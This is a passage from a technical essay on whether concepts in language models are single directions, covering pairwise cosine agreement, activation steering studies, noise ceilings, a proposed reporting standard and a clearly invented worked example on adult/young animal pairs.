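The shift depends on both the length and the angle of the difference vector. Projections are therefore the right measure for steering, although their dependence on length was a drawback in testing the cone claim. Steering can also work well when agreement is low. In LLaMA-2's whitened space, a pair can have a projection of 7 but a cosine of only 0.08, and steering still changes its odds by a factor of about 16, compared with 1.8 for a typical random pair. Successful steering thus shows that a pair's difference has a component along v, but that component may be only a small part of the difference.

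### Probing at the last layer

Under the cone claim, λ(x) · v determines the log-odds of every pair up to a positive factor. Below, we derive rather than measure how closely the log-odds of different pairs rise and fall together across contexts when the claim holds only approximately.

Let C be the covariance matrix of the context vectors over some collection of texts. The log-odds of pairs i and j are λ(x) · dᵢ and λ(x) · dⱼ, and their correlation across the texts is

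dᵢᵀ C dⱼ / √(dᵢᵀ C dᵢ × dⱼᵀ C dⱼ)

The correlation between the log-odds of pairs i and j is the cosine of their difference vectors, dᵢ and dⱼ, under the inner product defined by C. The mean pairwise cosine c under that inner product is therefore the average correlation between the pairs' log-odds. A value of 0.3 would mean that contexts favouring "queen" over "king" tend weakly to favour "woman" over "man". Replacing dⱼ with v gives the correlation between the probe's reading and the log-odds of pair i.

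Since this cosine is a correlation between outputs, it is the same for all models that make the same predictions, unlike the ordinary cosine. But it depends on the texts used, because the average correlation is higher when the context vectors vary more along the shared direction compared with other directions. Texts chosen to differ in gender would therefore make the male/female pairs look more consistent than ordinary texts would.

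A classifier can be accurate in a high-dimensional space even when the differences between paired vectors barely agree in direction. For example, two classes of vectors in 4,096 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart. A threshold halfway between the centres would misclassify only about one vector in 740. But if we pair vectors from the two classes at random, their differences have a c of about 0.004, because the distance between the centres is small compared with the total scatter across all the dimensions.

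A trained probe may also succeed by using correlations in its training data. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could use that correlation. A direction computed from counterfactual word pairs would not contain it.

### King to queen, French to Spanish

Park and colleagues demonstrated steering on contexts such as "Long live the", where the next word should be "king". Adding the male/female vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but not those of "King" over "king". Adding the capitalisation vector raised the odds of "King" over "king" but not those of "queen" over "king", and adding the French/Spanish vector changed neither.

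These plots add little to the projections, because the size of each shift follows from the algebra. "King" and "queen" were presumably also one of the 11 pairs that determined the male/female direction. The ranking of all possible next words is more informative, because it depends on how steering affects the entire vocabulary. In the "Long live the" example, "queen" rose from fourth place to first at a strength of 0.2. At 0.3, "king" was no longer among the top five, which now included "lady", "woman" and "women". Steering raises each word's score by the same amount in every context, so it also favours female words that fit the sentence poorly.

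In the probing test, the dot product of the context vector with the French/Spanish word direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages of random length, while the male/female direction did not. A direction estimated from words can therefore work on contexts. This doesn't show that individual translation pairs agree in direction, since the average difference between French and Spanish words is the same however the words are paired.

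### Steering in the middle layers

Most researchers steer at a middle layer. The later layers then transform the added vector in ways that depend on the text, so the exact formula no longer applies.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested a popular method called *contrastive activation addition*. Each item in their 40 datasets is a question with two answers, one of which matches a behaviour such as flattering the user. The method records the model's activations with each answer appended, subtracts one from the other and averages the differences over many items to get the steering vector. They varied the multiplier on this vector from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the average difference between the logit of the matching answer and that of the other. They fitted a line to this difference as a function of the multiplier, and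 defined *steerability* as the line's slope.

Steerability varied widely, both between datasets and between items in the same dataset. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the items the wrong way, as one would expect from a vector with no effect on the behaviour. The answer that matches the behaviour is labelled A as often as B, so a vector that only made "A" more likely would move half of the items the wrong way.

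Tan and colleagues found that in some datasets the model was easier to steer when the matching answer was A, and in others when it was B. Some datasets showed a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". Balancing the labels in the training data did not prevent these biases.

Across datasets, steerability in a Llama-2 chat model and a Qwen-1.5 chat model had a rank correlation of 0.77, so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. Steerability on these prompts correlated with steerability on the original prompts at 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They regard such transfer as a stricter test of linearity, since almost any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range.

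### Agreement and steering across 36 behaviours

The geometry of a dataset's activation differences might explain why the dataset matters so much. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied 36 of these behaviour datasets in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They computed a steering vector for each dataset at layer 13 from 250 items and tested it on 500 others. They measured agreement as the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. This measure is biased upward, but the bias was about the same for every dataset because each had 250 training items.

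Datasets with more agreement had larger steering effects and fewer items that moved the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, the differences pointed in directions similar to the steering vector, while in the six least steerable ones they were scattered or at right angles to it. The share of items moving the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% and was about a third overall. In his longer analysis of the same model, Braun reports significant rank correlations between agreement and steerability, average effect size and the share of items moving the wrong way.

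Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the method itself. The length of a steering vector is the average length of the differences times their average cosine with it (weighted by length). If the differences in two datasets have an average length of 10, but average cosines of 0.6 and 0.2, the steering vectors have lengths of 6 and 2. Braun and colleagues added most vectors without rescaling them, so in this example the dataset with more agreement would get a steering vector three times as long. They also found that the individual differences tended to be longer in the more steerable datasets.

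The share of items that move the wrong way is better evidence, because strengthening a push should rarely reverse its sign. This share suggests that agreement is related to reliability and not just to the size of the push.

The answer labels also add noise to agreement in these datasets. The activations come from the position of the answer label, so each difference contains the contrast between "A" and "B", with a sign that depends on which label matches the behaviour. Suppose every difference consists of the same behaviour component plus or minus a label component that is three times as long and at right angles to it. Then c is only about 0.1. Low agreement may therefore mean that the behaviour component is small compared with the label component, rather than that the behaviour lacks a direction.

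### The link in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) independently tested the link between agreement and steerability in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They used six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. They computed the steering vector and its agreement on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half.

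The average cosine with the steering vector correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. Each data point was one dataset at one layer, so the correlation might have arisen because some layers are better for steering than others. Across all models, however, it was still 0.68 after controlling for layer and 0.65 after controlling for dataset. Agreement is therefore a useful predictor, though a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained.

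A *signal-to-noise ratio* did slightly better overall. It is the squared distance between the average activations for the two classes of answer, divided by the total variance within those classes. The ratio doesn't depend on which activations belong to the same item, so it can predict a steering vector's success without any information about the pairing.

The ratio is closely related to c. In the notation of the class-separation formula, it equals D²/2s², so that formula becomes

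c ≈ ratio / (ratio + 1 − ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between partners' deviations from their class centres, is similar in all datasets, ranking the datasets by c or by the ratio gives the same order. A correlation between agreement and steerability could therefore arise even if steering requires only two well-separated classes, which is a much weaker condition than the cone claim requires.

Vector length alone does not seem to explain the signal-to-noise result. On the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the squared length of the steering vector and the within-class variance as separate predictors, and the full ratio generally did better, except in the smaller Qwen model. Similarly, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the activation difference and steering quality. That analysis did not measure whether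 the differences agreed in direction, so it does not test the link between agreement and steering.

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that agreement matters because it shows how well the steering vector matches the true direction of the behaviour. In artificial data with a known direction, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the estimated direction. The simulation has a true direction built in, so it can't show that real behaviours have one. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their results on real models are correlations, and that a third factor might cause both agreement and steerability.

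### A stable average of scattered differences

If the differences share one direction and are otherwise unrelated, the average of n of them has an expected cosine with that direction of roughly

√(nc / (1 + (n − 1)c))

| c | One difference | Average of 11 | Average of 50 | Average of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.98 | Above 0.99 |

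Agreement strongly affects how accurately we can estimate a direction from 11 word pairs, but it matters much less with 250 items, where even a c of 0.02 gives a fairly accurate estimate. Steering can still be unreliable when agreement is low with that many items, but a badly estimated average is unlikely to be the main reason.

The measurements fit this pattern. Braun compared steering vectors from small samples with the vector from all 500 items. For most datasets, 150 items were enough for a cosine above 0.95, and the more steerable datasets needed fewer. The smaller samples were part of the 500, which raises these cosines. Allowing for this overlap, and under the same assumptions as in the table, a c of about 0.04 would be enough for 150 items to reach 0.95. Braun and colleagues report that with 200 to 500 items, repeated samples gave vectors with cosines above 0.99. So a direction's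 stability across samples is no evidence that the individual differences agree well.

More than one direction can work for steering the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether the prompt included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no format steered clearly better than the others. The vectors differed most between formats that included the answer and formats that didn't, perhaps because the model's computation changes once the answer is in the prompt.

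Two steering vectors can work equally well if they have the same component along the direction that affects the answer. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction and their remaining components are orthogonal, their cosine with each other is only 0.09. So a steering vector that works may point mostly in directions that have no effect on the answer.

### When agreement is not enough

A concept's direction can be consistent and still be similar to another concept's direction. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimated directions for emotions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. The anger direction from half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. For happiness, the two values were 0.60 and 0.59. For sadness, the agreement between halves exceeded the similarity to the closest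 other emotion by 0.58. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. With so few emotions, this result is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to compare a concept's agreement with its similarity to related concepts.

The most direct challenge to the link comes from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three models exam questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. This worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, where it raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 6 to 26 percentage points, depending on the question set.

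Similarity between directions did not predict these effects consistently. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets were moderately aligned, yet steering had almost no effect on two of the three sets. In Gemma-3 12B, steering with a vector from one set worked on the others, even though it wasn't aligned with their vectors. However, that vector came from an early layer, and cosines between directions from different layers may mean little. The study also compared average vectors, so it doesn't show how well the individual differences behind each vector agreed.

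Nguyen and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether the model would mention the hint. Across four kinds of hint, probe accuracy was unrelated to the effect of steering in all of the models. This evidence is weak because there were only four kinds of hint, and the probes were only slightly better than chance on each. Still, there is a good reason why a concept could be easy to detect with a probe but hard to steer.

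*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the effect of steering depends on the steering direction's projection through the unembedding vectors. At the last layer, this projection determines the effect exactly. The study scored 24 families of concepts by how closely their representation in the middle layers lined up with the output. Across five models, this score had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering had no effect on them. For such a concept, the word-pair differences could all point the same way and the resulting direction would still be useless for steering.

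## How much agreement justifies calling a concept one direction?

A direction can steer a model even when the word pairs it was derived from barely agree, so successful steering does not show that a concept is one direction. Researchers also appear to have no accepted value of the mean pairwise cosine, c, at which to call a concept one direction. Park and colleagues allow for noise without saying how much. Fournier and colleagues ask "How similar is similar enough?" and answer with a comparison instead of a number. Sonthalia and colleagues rely on a significance test, and Lee and colleagues leave the tolerance to whoever makes the claim.

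### Six possible standards

Park and colleagues conclude that the differences within a concept point in a common direction "up to some noise". This is the closest standard to the cone claim, but no concept can fail it until someone sets a limit on the noise. Parallel differences plus noise could produce a c of 0.9 or, with much more noise, a c of 0.05.

Park and colleagues tested whether a concept's pairs align better than random pairs do. That is a much easier standard to meet than sharing one direction, and two separate clusters of words can meet it.

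Fournier and colleagues require true pairs to agree more than shuffled ones. They propose their Pairing Consistency Score (PCS) as the correct measure of a regularity and treat c as supplementary. Of the six standards, only this one tests whether it matters which word goes with which, but it is a poor measure of how parallel the differences are. Unrelated words paired across two classes that lie far apart can have nearly parallel differences, with a c of 0.82, and still fail because shuffling the pairs doesn't change how much they agree. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a concept can pass easily with a c of 0.05.

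One could instead set a minimum for the shared fraction c, such as 0.5. In the simple model of shared and private parts, this means at least half of each difference's squared length is shared. But the threshold is only a convention, and c also depends on the inner product.

A stricter test also requires that no second direction remains after subtracting the mean. This excludes concepts that split into two groups, which c alone can't do. But a concept whose pairs barely agree can still pass, because what is left after the subtraction may be spread thinly over many directions. A concept with a strongly shared direction can also fail, because half of its pairs also differ in something harmless, such as formality.

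The last option is to base the threshold on a stated use, which can keep it from being arbitrary. Suppose that steering at the last layer, at a strength of 0.4, has to multiply the odds of the second word by at least ten. The log-odds must then rise by 2.3, so each held-out pair needs a projection of at least 5.8. A direction that meets this threshold is useful, but the pairs may still differ mostly in other ways.

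The table applies the six standards to three kinds of relation. Fournier and colleagues give averages only for the four broad types in BATS, so the word2vec figures for country/capital are averages over all encyclopedic relations, and those for thing/part are averages over all lexicographic relations. An empty cell means nobody appears to have published the measurement.

| Standard | Inflection | Country/capital | Thing/part |
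|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel up to a stated amount of noise | | | |
| Above random pairs (LLaMA-2, projections) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above shuffled pairs (word2vec, PCS) | Yes, 0.851 | Barely, 0.559 | Barely, 0.539 |
| At least half shared (word2vec, c) | No, 0.295 | No, 0.198 | No, 0.031 |
| No second direction in the remainder | | | |
| Steers held-out pairs at the last layer (LLaMA-2, projections) | Mostly | Mostly | Doubtful |

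Inflections score well against both random and shuffled pairs, but the shared part is less than half. Country/capital and thing/part get opposite results against random pairs, although the types they belong to score almost the same against shuffled pairs. Country/capital belongs to the encyclopedic type, which is so mixed that its average may understate how well country/capital does. The two LLaMA-2 rows agree because they come from the same projections, so they count as one piece of evidence.

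### Why significance cannot settle it

In a high-dimensional space, almost any agreement is statistically significant, and the agreement needed for significance shrinks as the number of pairs grows. In 4,096 dimensions, a c of 0.006 is three standard deviations above isotropic chance with 11 pairs, while 0.0003 is enough with 200. A comparison with shuffled pairs has the same problem, because with enough pairs even a tiny excess over the shuffled value is significant.

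In the vision experiments of Sonthalia and colleagues, some transfers between kinds of image were statistically significant with average cosines of only 0.03 to 0.05. Their fragmentation score is the share of transfers that are not significant, and they note that it depends on the sample sizes. A concept could therefore stop counting as fragmented if enough images were added, even if the model stayed the same.

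Rejecting the hypothesis of no agreement doesn't confirm that there is one direction, because a test would also reject it for two groups of pairs with directions at right angles, or for two clusters of words with no matching partners. Testing the opposite hypothesis, that the differences are exactly parallel, is no more informative, because we already know it is false. It is more useful to estimate c with a confidence interval and check whether the whole interval lies above a minimum chosen beforehand.

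### What would make the claim falsifiable?

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers use "hypothesis" in two senses without distinguishing them. A statistical hypothesis is a formal statement for a test, with a null hypothesis, an alternative and a test statistic. A scientific hypothesis is a claim about the world that evidence could refute.

They see two problems with the statistical approach. First, a researcher has to assume what the vectors would look like without linear structure, and rejecting that assumption doesn't support any more specific claim. Second, the tests rely on assumptions about how the data arise that are hard to justify or may not hold beyond the dataset. They cite Guo and colleagues' test as an example of the second problem. That seems somewhat harsh, because shuffling descriptions among items doesn't require the vectors to follow a particular distribution. The first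 problem does apply, since Guo and colleagues' sums of word parts did better than every shuffled version but still left much of each word vector unexplained.

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that models represent all features as directions, is falsifiable, and Lee and colleagues regard features such as the circle of weekdays as counterexamples. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that models represent some features as directions, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them. New models also keep replacing the tested ones, and a result for one model may not hold for the next.

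One proposal is to make claims about one feature at a time and to specify the model, where in it the vectors come from, the exact definition of the feature, the data and the error tolerance. A feature then counts as linearly represented if some linear map predicts it from the vectors with an average error no greater than the tolerance. The separate claim that the model uses the feature requires an intervention to test.

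The result can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes predicted whether a stone was black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but they predicted whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent with 99% accuracy.

The survey's definition is about probes, not word pairs. A version for word pairs might read:

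*For pairs of concept W chosen by rule D, the unembedding vectors of model M have a mean pairwise cosine of at least c₀ under a stated inner product.*

This statement can be false, and anyone with the model can check it. It still doesn't supply a value for c₀.

One can reply that a claim doesn't need a cut-off to be useful or falsifiable. "Inflections agree more than part/whole pairs in this model" has none and could easily be wrong. A cut-off also discards information. Setting c₀ at 0.3 separates concepts at 0.29 and 0.31 but treats those at 0.31 and 0.9 alike. The case for fixing the model, vectors, feature and data seems convincing for every claim of this kind. Only a yes-or-no verdict needs a cut-off, which should be set before anyone sees the result.

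### The noise ceiling

Word pairs may disagree because the concept's differences are not parallel or because the word vectors are noisy. If training left random errors in the vectors, c would be below 1 even for a concept whose differences would otherwise be exactly parallel. The highest value a measure can reach despite such noise is its *noise ceiling*.

Training noise was a known problem in static word embeddings. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) compared ten randomised runs of word2vec and found that even words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that scores on analogy tests differed across 128 runs of a similar program, fastText, on shuffled copies of Wikipedia. Using the same random choices in every run would not help, because the distortion would still be there but would no longer vary, making the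 vectors look more reliable than they are.

Language models have similar problems with rare words. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, followed the word vectors of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B through 339 training checkpoints. The distances between less frequent words kept some correlation with their random starting values, while the distances between the most frequent words kept none. The words that changed most in the last 85% of training were rare ones moving closer to their own inflected forms. The difference vector of a rare inflected pair may therefore still be changing when training stops.

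Their main results are for input token embeddings, which training adjusts only when the token appears in the text. With softmax, training adjusts every unembedding vector at every step, so the amount of noise may differ there. Lists of single-token words also favour common words, which should reduce this kind of noise in Park and colleagues' data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found a similar pattern in models' predictions in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices in training, agreed less reliably on infrequent tokens and content words than on frequent tokens and function words.

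Retraining a model with other seeds could show how much of the scatter is noise. Scatter that comes from meaning, such as the role of "queen" in chess, should recur in every copy of the model, but scatter from the random start should not. Let r be the average cosine between a pair's difference vector in one copy and the same pair's difference vector in another. If the errors are independent across pairs and copies, only the reproducible parts of the differences overlap, and

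measured c = r × (c without noise)

The noise ceiling, r, is the value c would take if the reproducible parts were exactly parallel. A measured c of 0.3 would be 0.75 without noise if r were 0.4, but 0.33 if r were 0.9. Averaging c over many copies doesn't remove the noise, because noise lowers c by the same factor in each copy.

The copies don't share a coordinate system, so one first has to fit a map from one space to the other, using words that are not in the pairs. An imperfect map lowers r and makes the correction too large. It should lower the cosines between different pairs by about the same factor, however, so this ratio is a safer estimate of c without noise:

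(average cosine between different pairs in different copies) / (average cosine between the same pair in different copies)

Researchers can compare log-odds without the map by giving both copies the same texts and checking how closely the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in one copy follow those in the other. Noise in the context vectors also affects the result.

Even when r is high, the remaining scatter can come from something other than the concept. Tokens with several uses, such as "bas", affect every copy in the same way because all copies use the same tokenizer. Accidents of the training text also recur unless each copy is trained on a different sample of text. Guo and colleagues point out that a poor additive fit can come from missing or badly defined attributes as well as from non-linearity, and retraining would not distinguish these causes.

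A value of c corrected for noise describes what this kind of training tends to produce. The uncorrected c is the right one for a claim about a particular model, because the noise is part of that model's vectors and affects its predictions.

No study appears to have measured this ceiling for the difference vectors of counterfactual pairs in a language model. The closest is *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021), which measured the reliability of bias scores rather than agreement among difference vectors. It trained static word embeddings with several seeds and checked whether gender pairs gave the same bias scores each time. It also averaged the scores over seeds to remove the effect of the seed before examining other sources of disagreement.

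The models and methods for such a study exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty language model training runs and found that token representations remained similar across seeds. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trained ten copies of a GPT model for each of three training objectives. For each objective's 45 pairs of copies, it correlated the two copies' tables of distances between representations, which doesn't require mapping one copy's representation space onto the other's. To estimate margins of error, it left out one copy at a time, because comparisons that share a copy are not independent.

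### A reporting standard

A claim that a concept is one direction is easier to judge if it comes with the following information:

| What to report | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|
| Model, type of vector, and c under both the standard and the causal inner product | Equivalent models can have different angles |
| The full list of pairs, the rule for choosing them, and any repeated words or stems | Pairs may differ in more than the concept, and related pairs inflate agreement |
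| Number of pairs, and c with a margin of error | Some measures are too high for short lists, and significance doesn't show size |
| c for random pairs and for shuffled pairs | Two clusters of words can agree without matching partners |
| The spread of the pairwise cosines and a check for a second direction | Very different structures can have the same c |
| The noise ceiling, or a statement that it is unknown | Low agreement may come from training noise |
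| The minimum agreement or intended use, set beforehand | A cut-off chosen afterwards can fit any result |

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) is a useful example of how to choose pairs. It adds 23 concepts to Park and colleagues' 27 and aims to match the words in each new pair on word class, word structure and frequency. Each new concept has 50 pairs, which avoids the problems of short lists, but some of the original 27 have only four to six.

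### A verdict on 30 invented pairs

Suppose that a team tests the concept adult/young on 30 pairs of animal words, such as "dog" and "puppy", with no word used twice. Before looking at the vectors, the team decides to call the concept one direction only if three conditions hold. The true pairs must agree more than shuffled pairs, at least half of the reproducible part of the differences must be shared, and no second direction may stand out. For steering, the team requires only that at least 90% of held-out pairs move the right way. It retrains the model with a second seed and gets these invented results:

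| Measure | Standard dot product | Causal inner product |
|---|---|---|
| c, true pairs | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| c, shuffled pairs | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| c, random pairs | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same pair in the two copies | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Different pairs in the two copies | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| c without noise (ratio of the last two) | 0.40 | 0.33 |

None of 9,999 shuffles reaches the true c under either inner product, so p is 0.0001 and c depends on pairing each word with its correct partner. Once the mean is subtracted, the largest share of the remainder along any one direction is 6%, which is within the 5% to 8% range for sets of 30 random pairs. There is no sign of a second direction, although 30 pairs might be too few to reveal a weak one.

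The concept fails on the shared fraction. The estimate without noise is 0.40 (margin of error 0.32 to 0.48) with the standard dot product and 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) with the causal inner product, so both intervals lie entirely below one half. The direction is good enough for steering, because 29 of the 30 held-out pairs move the right way. The exception is "goat" and "kid", and "kid" usually means a child.

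By its own standard, the team shouldn't call adult/young one direction. It can report that the pairs share a component that is enough for steering. Depending on the inner product, this component makes up about a sixth or a quarter of the differences in this model, and about a third or two fifths of their reproducible part. With a minimum of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same data would have passed with the standard dot product and been inconclusive with the causal one.
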